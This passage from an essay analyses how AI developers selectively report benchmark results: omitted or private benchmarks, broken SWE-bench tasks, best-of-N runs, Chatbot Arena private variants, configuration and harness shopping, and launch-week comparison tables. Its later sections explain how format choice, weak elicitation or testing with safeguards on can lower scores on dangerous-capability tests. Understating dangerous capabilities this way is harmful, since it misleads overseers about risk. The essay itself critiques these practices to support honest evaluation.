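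Selective choice is especially hard to check when a benchmark is private. Outsiders can't rerun Expert-SWE to confirm the 73.1%, and they can't tell whether it was OpenAI's only internal coding test or the most flattering of ten. Readers can notice a missing score on a public benchmark, but not an unpublished score on a test they don't know exists. For example, R&D World (2026) marked GPT-5.5 "NA" on SWE-bench Verified in its table of recent models' scores, and a reader could ask why.

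Public tests leak into training data, which is a good argument for keeping tests private. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls for more privately written benchmarks for this reason. However, keeping tests private can distort scores in a different way.

A private benchmark is a little more informative when the developer also tests rival models on it. In the Astra launch, OpenAI reported that its model completed 63.9% of an internal set of database tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 57.8%. A buyer learns more from this comparison than from an improvement over last year's model, but OpenAI still picked the tasks, ran both models and decided to publish the result.

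### When the benchmark really is broken

Developers can reply that they drop benchmarks that no longer work. Some are saturated, meaning the best models all score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models score above 90% on MMLU, the broad academic test, and that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score. The omission matters little to readers comparing those two models. It matters more to smaller developers, because Indian models have some of their strongest results on MMLU, and buyers can no longer compare those results with the leaders' scores. The study warns that a developer may also leave out a benchmark for strategic or cost reasons. Saturation, at least, is easy to check, because anyone can see whether the published scores cluster near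 the maximum.

Broken tests are harder to judge, and the best-documented cases are the two SWE-bench benchmarks. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, which it had created. It had audited 138 of the 500 problems, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of those audited. The most common flaw was a test that rejected correct code for lacking a detail missing from the task description, such as a particular function name. OpenAI also found that its own model and ones from Anthropic and Google could all reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory.

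The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems that OpenAI audited, and amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or about 16%. A model that failed all 82 would score at most about 84%. In June, according to the table in R&D World, Anthropic reported 95.0% for its Claude Fable 5 model, which requires solving at least 57 of the 82. OpenAI may have overstated how hard those problems were, or the model may have been good at guessing unstated requirements. The answers may also have been in its training data, which would support OpenAI's decision.

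The Decoder saw a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better than they are. The evidence for that motive is weak, because OpenAI disclosed that its own models had the same problem.

OpenAI advised developers to report SWE-Bench Pro instead. The Decoder reported that by June, Claude Fable 5 was scoring about 80% on it, while GPT-5.5 was still at 58.6%. In July, OpenAI withdrew its advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Five engineers reviewed each task and put the total at 249. Some broken tasks rejected correct solutions, and others accepted incomplete ones.

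The timing suited OpenAI, which was more than 20 points behind on a benchmark it had recommended. But the audit looks careful, and a benchmark with 200 broken tasks is a poor measure of a model's ability. The important question is whether Anthropic's lead would hold on the sound tasks. A gap of 21 points on 731 tasks is about 156 tasks, fewer than OpenAI judged broken, so the entire gap could lie in the broken tasks. This would be an extreme result, with Fable 5 passing most of them and GPT-5.5 failing most, but the published totals can't exclude it. A list of the broken tasks and each model's result on every task would show whether the lead holds, but Ganhotra reports that OpenAI did not publish its task-by-task labels for either benchmark.

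### Telling a justified omission from a convenient one

Real developers, like Norwell with its faulty science benchmark, may act on flaws only when it suits them. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of that benchmark's appearances in Baack and colleagues' collection came after this report. If developers drop one flawed benchmark but keep highlighting another, flaws alone can't explain their choices.

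Readers can trust an omission more when the developer states a rule for it that doesn't depend on scores. Dau and colleagues praise a study whose researchers used only 17 of the archive's datasets and explained that they chose small ones because their method was slow. Anyone can look up the sizes and check whether the researchers left out other small datasets. An AI developer could similarly publish a rule such as "we drop any benchmark when an audit finds that more than 10% of its tasks are broken" before the audit, and apply it to its best results as well as its worst.

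Better still, the developer can report the score and explain what is wrong with the test. In the GPT-5.5 launch, the SWE-Bench Pro row carried a note about evidence of memorisation. Ganhotra objects that companies keep reporting numbers they know to be doubtful, and the score may be a poor measure of coding ability, but publishing it with a warning guards against selective reporting better than leaving it out. It also takes up only one row in a table. Dau and colleagues likewise reject limited space as an excuse, because a single chart can summarise any number of datasets.

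Readers can also compare a report with those of rival companies. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) selected only benchmarks that at least two of five recent release reports had cited, to avoid one-off picks. A developer that omits a test all its competitors report should explain why. This comparison misses private benchmarks and any weakness that every leading model shares.

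Asking developers to promise to report everything may not be enough. From about 2006 to 2011, researchers who wanted access to the UCR archive had to pledge informally to test on all of its datasets. Some tested on only a few anyway, and Dau and colleagues suspect that some of these researchers did not cite the archive so that nobody would notice.

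## Running a test many times and reporting one result

A developer that has settled on its benchmarks can still choose which run of each one to publish. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two runs with identical settings often give different scores. If a developer runs a test ten times and reports only the highest score, that score is a real measurement but will be too high on average.

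### How much the best run gains

Suppose that a model's true average score is m, and that single runs vary around m with normally distributed noise of standard deviation s. The developer makes N independent runs and keeps the best. All N runs fall below m + zs with probability Φ(z)^N, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. This gives the distribution of the best score, whose average exceeds m by

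s × ∫ z · N · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(N−1) dz,

where φ is the standard normal density. The integral depends only on N. It is about 1.16 for five runs, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty.

Suppose Norwell's next model solves each of 500 coding tasks 70% of the time. If the tasks are independent, the standard deviation of a run's score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.05 percentage points. The best of ten runs would be, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 73.2%. A company that wanted a low score on a test of dangerous abilities could instead report its worst run of ten, which would average about 66.8% under the same assumptions.

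At an average of 70%, s can exceed 2.05 points only if tasks tend to fail together, for example because a server slows down during a run. A real benchmark has easy tasks that the model always solves and hard ones that it never solves, and neither kind adds variation between runs. This is because a task that the model solves with probability p adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number solved, and p(1 − p) is zero when p is 0 or 1. Suppose the model always solves 300 of the 500 tasks, never solves 100 and solves the other 100 half the time. It still averages 70%, but s falls to √(100 × 0.25) / 500, or one point, and the best of ten runs averages 71.5%.

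| Runs made | Best run, if every task has a 70% chance | Best run, if only 100 tasks vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 72.4% | 71.2% |
| 10 | 73.2% | 71.5% |
| 20 | 73.8% | 71.9% |

Even a small gain can decide which model comes first. Suppose two models are equally good, and Norwell reports the best of ten runs while its rival reports its only run. Ignoring ties, Norwell's reported score will be higher 10 times out of 11, however small the noise is, because all 11 scores come from the same distribution and each is equally likely to be the highest.

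### How much identical runs differ

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this noise on SWE-bench Verified. It tested three open models in two harnesses at two randomness settings, running each of the 12 combinations ten times. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in one harness with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, about half the upper limit of 2.15 points, which would apply if every task were equally hard. Its best run scored 65.0%, 1.5 points above its average and close to the 1.7 points the formula predicts.

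Setting the randomness to zero did not remove the noise. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change a word, and an agent's later steps build on that change. In one pair of runs at zero, a model wrote the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), then phrased its next step slightly differently. In one run it searched a single file, put its code in the wrong place and failed the task. In the other it searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

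Short tests are much noisier. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 15 retail tasks from τ-bench, a test of agents that use tools and talk to a simulated customer. It scored 0.733 in the first run and 0.867 in a second run with the same configuration, because two tasks went from fail to pass. A difference that large is not unusual with only 15 tasks. Scores on single tasks with partial credit can vary even more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, describes a task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

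Public leaderboards also contain some accidental repeats. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found five combinations of model and harness with more than one submission to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The gaps between the highest and lowest scores for each combination were 13, 15, 27, 41 and 116 tasks. The median gap, 27 tasks, is 5.4 percentage points. This probably overstates rerun noise, because the submissions came on different dates and the harness may have changed in between. The largest gap came from three submissions that solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, which looks more like a software change than luck.

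But the leaders are so close that even random variation between repeated runs can affect their ranking. The top eight entries on that leaderboard were within 14 tasks of each other when Liu and colleagues retrieved it in July 2026. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a median standard deviation of 1.5 points, at which the best of ten runs would score about 2.3 points, or 11 to 12 tasks, above the average. They calculate that a developer needs about nine runs of each model to reliably detect a two-point improvement, and 36 for a one-point improvement. Long agent tests are expensive to run, so many developers have an innocent reason for running them only once.

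### Three practices called "best of N"

People use "best of N" for discarding unfavourable runs, for testing many versions of a model and releasing one, and for a product that writes several answers and picks one. These practices affect the reader very differently.

When a developer discards a single model's lower-scoring runs, the higher score it reports is due only to luck. In the example above, Norwell reports 73.2%, but its customers can expect 70%.

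Testing several variants of a model, such as versions with different final training, is ordinary product development. Some variants are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the variants' true abilities have standard deviation t and the test's noise has standard deviation s, the best observed score exceeds the variants' average by √(t² + s²) times the same multiplier as before. A share t² / (t² + s²) of that excess is real. When t and s are equal, half of the gain disappears if the developer tests the winner again. The developer can fix this with little extra work by retesting the chosen variant and publishing only the new score, as long as it sells the same variant it tested.

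A product may also sample many answers to each question and choose one by vote or with a checking program. This is legitimate if the developer discloses it, because customers get the same process. Readers need to know how many answers the product generates, since each one costs money, and whether any rival score it is compared with came from a single attempt.

The disclosure matters because choosing the best attempt on every task raises scores far more than choosing the best complete run. One model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of the tasks in a single attempt on average, but solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, a measure called pass@5. A product that makes five attempts could at best match the pass@5 score, because it has to choose among them without the benchmark's tests to identify a successful one. The same model solved only 15.5% of tasks on all five attempts,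 which would matter more to a customer who needs reliability.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute over this kind of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, not counting ties.

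*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) reported that Chatbot Arena let some companies privately test many unreleased variants at once and publish a score only for the one they chose. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected 5,864 contests and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Another 16 on the separate leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories.

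These counts depend on the models' outputs about themselves, and the researchers could not identify 14 of the private models. They also couldn't see the private scores. They therefore showed that Meta could have picked the best of 27, but not that it did.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* used a simulation to estimate how much testing several variants and reporting only the best could raise a score. It drew the variants' true scores from a normal distribution centred on 1200, kept the highest, and repeated this 100 times for each number of variants. With ten variants, the best score was about 100 points above the average. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread of the distribution arbitrarily.

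The objection is right, because the simulation shows that testing more variants helps, but the size of the gain depends on an assumption about how much the variants differ. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and nobody had measured how much a company's variants differ. The researchers' May 2025 revision keeps the 100-point figure in the main text, but an appendix gives a gain of 50 points from 20 variants, which implies a standard deviation of only 27. Singh and colleagues' slides for the NeurIPS conference later that year omit the 100-point figure.

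The two sides are much closer on how much of the gain is luck. After 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points. Singh and colleagues estimate that the best score among 50 identical variants would be 17.7 points too high. Their approximation overestimates the effect for 50 variants, and multiplying the standard error by the exact factor of 2.25 gives about 14 points. LMArena estimates 11 points for the same case. An error of any of these sizes would raise a model's expected win rate against an equal rival from 50% to about 52%. That could move the model up a few places in a crowded table but would not make a weak model look strong.

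Any larger gain has to come from real differences between variants. In another of the researchers' examples, the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and by the formula above about nine-tenths of the winner's lead would be real. LMArena argues that it is good to help companies find their best model, and according to The Decoder, its operators had earlier called the practice a legitimate way to learn which variant users prefer. This is a fair defence of the score as a measure of what the site's visitors like. But a company that picks the favourite of 27 variants has selected for those visitors' tastes, so readers who take the score as a measure of general ability may be misled even if the whole gain is real.

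The researchers also tried the method on the live site. Two identical copies of a small Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the researchers had omitted the margins of error for the identical copies, about ±20 points for one and ±27 for the other, and that these margins overlapped.

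Given the margins, the 17-point gap could easily be chance. However, a company that can submit twice and keep the higher score benefits from such chance differences. With margins that wide, the higher-scoring of two identical copies would on average score about seven points above its true level. One pair of copies is too little data to measure this effect, but the seven-point estimate is calculated from the width of the margins.

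The two sides also disagree about whether access was fair. LMArena says it published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024, that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it helped Cohere test nine. It also promised future rules would explicitly allow every provider to test multiple variants, which suggests the existing rules did not make this clear.

Choosing a variant is worse when the public can't get the one that was tested, because users can learn little about the model they can download from even an accurate score for a different one. Meta's leaderboard entry for Llama 4 Maverick was a version customised to appeal to voters. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the version that Meta had released for download.

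The site, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. According to *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, which Arena last updated in April 2026, the site labels the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive after release. These votes come after the company has chosen a model, so they gradually correct the part of the score that was luck. A company that wants an early score for a model must confirm in writing that it will release that same model. Nobody can stop a test of a model that is already public.

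Companies may still test multiple variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test is finished. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a newer version of the policy, keeps these rules. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every variant's score permanently and to set a public limit, such as three variants at a time. The current policy does neither, so readers of the leaderboard can't tell whether a company tested one variant or 27.

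### Five runs, a mean and an error bar

Researchers often recommend that developers make several runs and report the average with a margin of error. This is good advice, but a developer can follow it and still publish only its best result. Suppose Norwell runs its 500-task benchmark in ten batches of five runs and publishes the batch with the highest average. The average of a batch has a standard deviation of 2.05 / √5, or about 0.92 points, so the best of the ten averages 70 + 1.54 × 0.92 ≈ 71.4%. The model report can accurately state "71.4%, mean of five runs, standard error 0.9 points" without mentioning the other nine batches.

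The error bar measures only how much the five published runs differ from each other, so it contains no information about the other 45. Readers can't use it to spot a lucky batch, because when scores are normally distributed, a batch's average is statistically independent of the spread within it. A 95% confidence interval lies entirely above the true score 2.5% of the time when only one batch is run, and 22% of the time when the best of ten is reported.

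Averaging reduces how much selection can inflate a score. If Norwell had published the best single run out of the same 50, the published score would have averaged 74.6%, so reporting five-run means cuts the expected excess from 4.6 points to 1.4. A standard that requires several runs therefore helps somewhat. But Norwell could still truthfully report five runs under STREAM, and readers could learn about the other nine batches only from a run log.

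A team could report an inflated score without intending to mislead anyone. When a batch scores unexpectedly low, engineers may look for a fault, find that a server timed out, and rerun the batch. They may not check batches that score unexpectedly high. Every discarded batch then had a real fault, but the published average is still too high. Defining which faults justify a rerun, and applying that rule to high and low scores alike, would prevent this.

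Outsiders have a better chance of detecting discarded runs than omitted benchmarks, because reruns usually won't reproduce a lucky score. If somebody else ran Norwell's configuration five times, they would get about 70% on average. One such check would prove little, because the outsider's average would also vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.92 points. But if Norwell had selected its runs in the same way on 20 similar benchmarks, the average gap of 1.4 points would be about six times its standard error, far too large to be due to chance. Epoch AI's reruns of GPQA Diamond found no such gap, but a single test that short can't rule out an excess of a point or two. A wider check will be difficult while developers publish so few of their settings.

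## Choosing the test setup after seeing scores

A high score from a lucky run tends to drop when someone repeats the run. A developer can also try several configurations and report the one that scores best. That score may hold up in every rerun, because the configuration suits the model.

Configuration shopping means running the final test under several configurations and choosing which one to report after seeing the scores. In honest tuning, engineers also try several configurations, but they do so on separate tasks and choose one before running the final test. When comparing models, they also put similar effort into tuning the others. The two practices can look alike day to day, because both involve changing a prompt and checking whether the score went up.

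Suppose Norwell's model and its rival's are equally good, and that the true scores of Norwell's 12 configurations have a standard deviation of 3 points. Each run adds noise of 2.05 points, as before. The best of 12 normal draws lies about 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so Norwell's best score should beat its average configuration by about

1.63 × √(3² + 2.05²) ≈ 5.9 points.

If the rival's model gets one run in an average setup, Norwell appears to lead by 5.9 points. An outsider who reruns both published configurations will remove the roughly 1.9 points that came from luck and still find a lead of 4.0. The rival's engineers could have gained about as much by searching for a good configuration of their own, but the outsider may reasonably conclude from the rerun that most of the lead was real.

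### One test, 26 configurations

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) measured how much room there is for this on multiple-choice tests. It tested 12 open models on the same 3,679 questions from four common benchmarks, including MMLU, under 26 configurations, with sampling randomness turned off. In 24 of the configurations, the model wrote out its answer. These combined six orderings of the answer options with four ways of presenting the question, such as labelling the options with letters or digits. The other two used likelihood scoring, which takes the option whose text the model assigns the highest probability. An ordinary evaluator might use and defend any of the 26.

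Four models came first in at least one configuration. The table shows these four and the model that came last in the reference configuration, which used letter labels, the original order and written answers.

| Model | Reference score | Highest score | Lowest score | Configurations won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4-31b | 88.0% | 88.6% | 30.6% | 16 |
| llama3.3-70b | 83.2% | 83.2% | 52.0% | 1 |
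| qwen3-14b | 79.9% | 80.4% | 55.9% | 8 |
| mixtral-8x7b | 62.9% | 66.1% | 47.6% | 1 |
| llama3.2-3b | 54.7% | 60.8% | 39.5% | 0 |

By picking the best of all 26 configurations, the maker of gemma4-31b could have gained only 0.6 points over the reference, while someone who wanted a low score could have taken off 57.4 points by picking the worst. Averaged over all 12 models, the best configuration beats the reference by about 1.4 points and the worst falls short of it by about 34. This is probably because the reference is a very ordinary way to ask a multiple-choice question and developers train their models to handle it well, so other configurations have little room to raise the score and many ways to lower it.

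The winner changes mainly because strong models lose points, not because weaker ones gain them. qwen3-14b never scores above 80.4%, so in each of its eight wins gemma4-31b must have been at least 7.6 points below its own reference score. Six of those wins came when Parupudi labelled the options with digits instead of letters. With the question wording unchanged, this switch moved first place from gemma4-31b to qwen3-14b for each of the six option orders. mixtral-8x7b, eleventh in the reference configuration, won one configuration under likelihood scoring with at most 66.1%, so no other model scored above 66.1% there.

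A developer that wants to look better than a rival can therefore gain more by choosing the rival's configuration than by choosing its own. In the extreme case, the maker of llama3.2-3b, the smallest of the 12 models, could accurately report its model's highest score of 60.8% beside gemma4-31b's lowest of 30.6%. Nobody would believe this comparison, because gemma4-31b's usual scores are well known, but a rival's score five points below its usual level would be much harder to notice.

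The study's weakest finding is that any of four models could win, depending on the configuration. llama3.3-70b won its configuration by one question and mixtral-8x7b won by three, both under likelihood scoring, which some evaluators consider unsuitable for chat models. One benchmark always had the correct answer first in the reference order, and leaving it out reduces the four winners to three. The finding that either gemma4-31b or qwen3-14b could win is well supported, because gemma4-31b won its 16 configurations by a median of 181.5 questions and qwen3-14b won its eight by a median of 98.5.

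A developer could not reverse every ranking, since mixtral-8x7b beat llama3.2-3b in all 26 configurations. But gemma4-12b and qwen3-14b were only 0.1 points apart in the reference configuration, and their order reversed in 21 of the 26. Larger leads could also reverse. Although qwen3-4b led gemma4-e4b by 4.8 points there, it scored lower in 12 of the 26.

The models have 3 to 70 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. Parupudi does not claim that the same margins apply to coding and agent tasks, or to leading commercial models, which he could not test in this way.

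### Harnesses for agents

On agent tasks, the harness can also raise a score considerably. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects examples. On SWE-bench Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in SEAL, a standard harness, and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in SEAL, so changing the harness raised one model's score by about twice the gap between the first and sixth models. On SWE-bench Verified, xAI's Grok 4 scored 58.6% in the SWE-agent harness and between 72% and 75% in xAI's own.

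These examples were chosen to support an argument, and a company's own harness may differ from a standard one in time limits and number of attempts as well as in design. But public leaderboard results also suggest that the harness affects scores. Liu and colleagues audited the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine harnesses and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 points, while the scores of the top 30 entries covered 8.8 points. Different teams submitted the Claude entries at different times, so some of the range may reflect how hard each team worked.

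A harness that helps every model equally changes their scores but not their ranking. Zhang and colleagues cite a nearly equal effect on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. When testers replaced SWE-agent with a general-purpose harness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. Both lost 34 points, so Claude stayed 22 points ahead. Rankings can change when a harness suits some models better than others. Liu and colleagues found that one harness beat another when both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lost to it when both used GPT-4o. Because the effect can vary by model, subtracting a fixed number of points from every score can't correct for the harness.

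Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how often this matters. They analysed 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 agent benchmarks and asked how far two harnesses would agree about the ranking of the same models on the same tasks. For a test with n tasks, their measure of agreement is

(M + T/n) / (M + T/n + H + R/n).

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. T is the variance from particular models suiting particular tasks, and H is the variance from particular models suiting particular harnesses. R is the remaining variance. An agreement of 1 would mean that changing the harness never alters the models' relative standing. Estimates of agreement ranged from 0.151 on one benchmark to 0.852 on another. At the low end, a developer that tried a second harness would have a good chance of finding that the models ranked in a different order.

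Adding tasks does little to fix this. As n grows, T/n and R/n shrink towards zero but H stays the same size, so agreement approaches M / (M + H). If H is as large as M, that limit is 0.5. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings themselves by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1. Testing in more harnesses would help more. The estimates for individual benchmarks are rough, because nine of the 22 benchmarks come from a leaderboard that used only two or three harnesses on each.

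In the same data, Hardy and colleagues found that benchmarks ranked fixed combinations of model and harness very reliably (0.935 to 0.994), but ranked the underlying models with reliability ranging from 0.148 to 0.841. A developer may therefore have good evidence that its coding product solves more of these tasks than a competitor's, even when it lacks good evidence that its model is better.

Developers can also automate the search for a good harness. Zhang and colleagues report a system that repeatedly rewrote the harness around GPT-5.4 and raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. Such a search is tuning if the developer runs it on separate tasks, but it is shopping for a setup if the developer runs it on the published test and keeps the best result. Automation lets the developer try far more setups than a team of engineers could by hand.

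### Four launches in one week

Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September 2026, in a week when Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also announced major models, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). All four companies published a score on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. Marie put the scores side by side, and they look directly comparable: 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

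DeepSWE has a leaderboard. Epoch AI says that every model on it runs four times in the same harness and has a separate entry for each level of reasoning effort. This setting controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Google and Meta both took their rivals' DeepSWE scores from the leaderboard, according to Marie's description of their methodology pages. Meta tested its own model through its own service, the developer site Tenten reports.

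Meta's 75.4% also comes from a setting that customers could not use. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* labels the score "max", and TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* explains that Meta was withholding this setting for extra safety testing. The label is accurate, but readers would need to know which settings customers could use to understand why it matters.

OpenAI states under its tables that scores are "the maximum at any effort", so Astra's 74.1% is the best result from an unstated number of effort levels. The 67.4% for Fable 5.1 in the same row matches Anthropic's system card. Muse Spark 1.3, the only one of the other three that outscored Astra, has no column in OpenAI's table. OpenAI may have left it out because it came out late or because customers couldn't use the setting. A reader of that table alone would still see Astra in first place.

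The top three scores differ by at most 1.7 points, a tiny gap of about two tasks out of 113. Fable 5.1 trails Muse Spark by eight points, or about nine tasks, which is enough to take more seriously. OpenAI's table gives Anthropic's older models higher scores than Fable 5.1, with 69.9% for Fable 5 and 73.7% for Opus 5. If Anthropic had tried many DeepSWE configurations to get a flattering score, it would probably have found one higher than 67.4%.

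Marie argues that OpenAI copied whole blocks of rivals' scores from Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI's page supports this for Humanity's Last Exam, where its scores for three Claude models (65.0%, 63.8% and 63.6%) match Anthropic's. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, Marie quotes 42.0% for Fable 5 and 52.3% for Opus 5, but OpenAI's page lists 44.5% and 52.6%, so OpenAI may have updated the row or taken parts of it from elsewhere.

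OpenAI's row for a scientific version of that benchmark seems to combine scores from two sources. Its 52.6% for Fable 5.1 is Anthropic's figure, but its 30.0% for Opus 5 differs from Anthropic's 29.0% and matches the public leaderboard, which uses the Claude Code harness, according to a blog post by the software company Vellum. The one-point difference is too small to matter here, but readers who see two Claude models in adjacent columns will assume that both were tested with the same setup.

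On other benchmarks, the scores for a single model are far apart:

| Model and benchmark | Anthropic's figure | Meta's figure | OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 75.4% | 68.3% | 70.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, AutomationBench (office workflows) | 26.9% | 50.3% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AutomationBench | 19.6% | 46.7% | 18.1% |

The AutomationBench scores on Meta's and OpenAI's launch pages aren't comparable, so they don't show which company's model is better at office work. Meta reports 49.6% for Muse Spark 1.3, and OpenAI reports 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, scores 28.6 points higher in Meta's table than in OpenAI's. Something Meta did differently made the test much easier or the models much more effective. If it raised Astra's score by even a third as much, Astra would be ahead of Muse Spark.

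These gaps are not evidence that Meta treated rival models unfairly. Both rivals scored much higher in Meta's AutomationBench setup than their makers had reported, and Meta's table shows Opus 5 ahead of Muse Spark on that test.

### Reusing published scores

Companies have good reasons to copy a rival's published score. Marie points out that copying can be better than rerunning the rival's model in an unfamiliar or poorly tuned setup, if the developer names the source and the test is the same. The rival's engineers know their model best and want it to do well. Copying also protects the developer from suspicion that it deliberately lowered the rival's score, and it saves the cost of a long agent test.

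Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 states that scores for other developers' models generally come from those developers or public leaderboards, although Anthropic ran some tests itself. *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, an earlier methodology page, similarly states that Google DeepMind takes rivals' scores from their own reports and prefers results at the highest reasoning setting available.

Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, written for the first model in that series, goes further, with Meta generally reporting either a rival's own score or Meta's attempt to reproduce it, whichever is more favourable to the rival. Such a rule limits configuration shopping by preventing a developer from picking a rival's worse result. Tenten reports a similar rule for version 1.3, under which Meta chose the highest *comparable* score.

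Whoever compiles a comparison table has to decide which scores are comparable. Meta listed Opus 5 at 68.3% on OSWorld 2.0, although Anthropic had announced 75.4% a day earlier. Meta may not have had time to use the new figure, or it may have had good reason to reject it. OpenAI notes that Anthropic's score came from modified tasks and grading, and that its own table uses results from the official settings. That seems fairer, but it also determined which model came first, because Astra's 72.6% is above Opus 5's official score of 70.2% and below Anthropic's 75.4%. Google used the 75.4% from Anthropic's announcement. Google and OpenAI each had a defensible rule for choosing scores, but their figures for Opus 5 differ by more than five points.

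A comparison can use the same tests for every model but tune the settings more carefully for some. Marie warns that a new model may get a fresh evaluation, the newest harness, the highest effort and a long search for good settings, while the results for its competitors are older or lower-effort. Tenten reports that Meta described its settings for other companies' models as best-effort and not necessarily what their makers would have chosen. Norwell's apparent 5.9-point lead over an equal rival came from this kind of unequal tuning.

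Giving every model the same harness does not make the tuning equal either, because engineers may have spent months fitting that harness to one of them. Norwell's harness added seven points to its own model's score on the coding benchmark and five to its rival's. A developer could give each model's engineers the same number of trials on practice tasks, but rival companies rarely cooperate like this before a launch. Without that cooperation, the developer can run the rival's model in a common harness and in the rival's own product, and report both scores.

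OpenAI's launch page shows how much difference a single limit can make. On a new test of whether models can exploit recent flaws in web browsers, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. A footnote explains that Sol's score is an artifact of a 300-turn limit, which customers using its highest setting would not face. At similar settings with fewer limits, Sol scored 11.5%, which reduces Astra's advantage from about seven times to a little over three. OpenAI disclosed all of this, so careful readers can account for it, but the table lists Sol's score as 5.5%.

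### The same freedom used to lower a score

A developer can benefit from a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, and Parupudi's results suggest that low scores are easy to find. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60% on a test, the choice of configuration could determine whether a model needed them. Each of the 12 models in the grid scored above 60% in at least one configuration and below 60% in at least one other. Gemma4-31b's lowest score was 30.6%, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The grid's questions cover general knowledge, not weapons, so these results illustrate how the choice of format can affect scores but don't estimate its effect on any real danger test.

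Weak elicitation can lower a score even if nobody intends it to, because the score depends on when people stop looking for a better configuration. Engineers who get 31% on a coding test will suspect a fault and try something else, but a team that hopes a model is harmless has less reason to question the same score on a virology test.

A score is only a lower bound on ability, so reporting the highest score from many configurations is the cautious choice when testing for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's rule of reporting the highest score at any effort setting makes Astra look as capable as possible on programming tests and as dangerous as possible on cybersecurity tests.

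Developers also choose whether to test a model with its safeguards on, which can lower its score. If a model refuses 60% of the questions on a biology test and the graders count refusals as failures, it can't score above 40%, even if it could answer every question correctly. That score is a reasonable measure of what an ordinary user can get from the product today, but STREAM warns that it isn't a reasonable measure of the danger once users bypass the safeguards.

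Anthropic sells the same model in two forms. Fable 5.1 blocks some dangerous requests, while Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, has looser safeguards. According to the system card, Anthropic chooses which to test "depending on context" and notes the choice each time. It tested Mythos for its overall assessment of catastrophic risk, which is the more cautious option. But this rule leaves the choice to the developer, so a less careful company could follow it and test only the more restricted version where a high score would be awkward.

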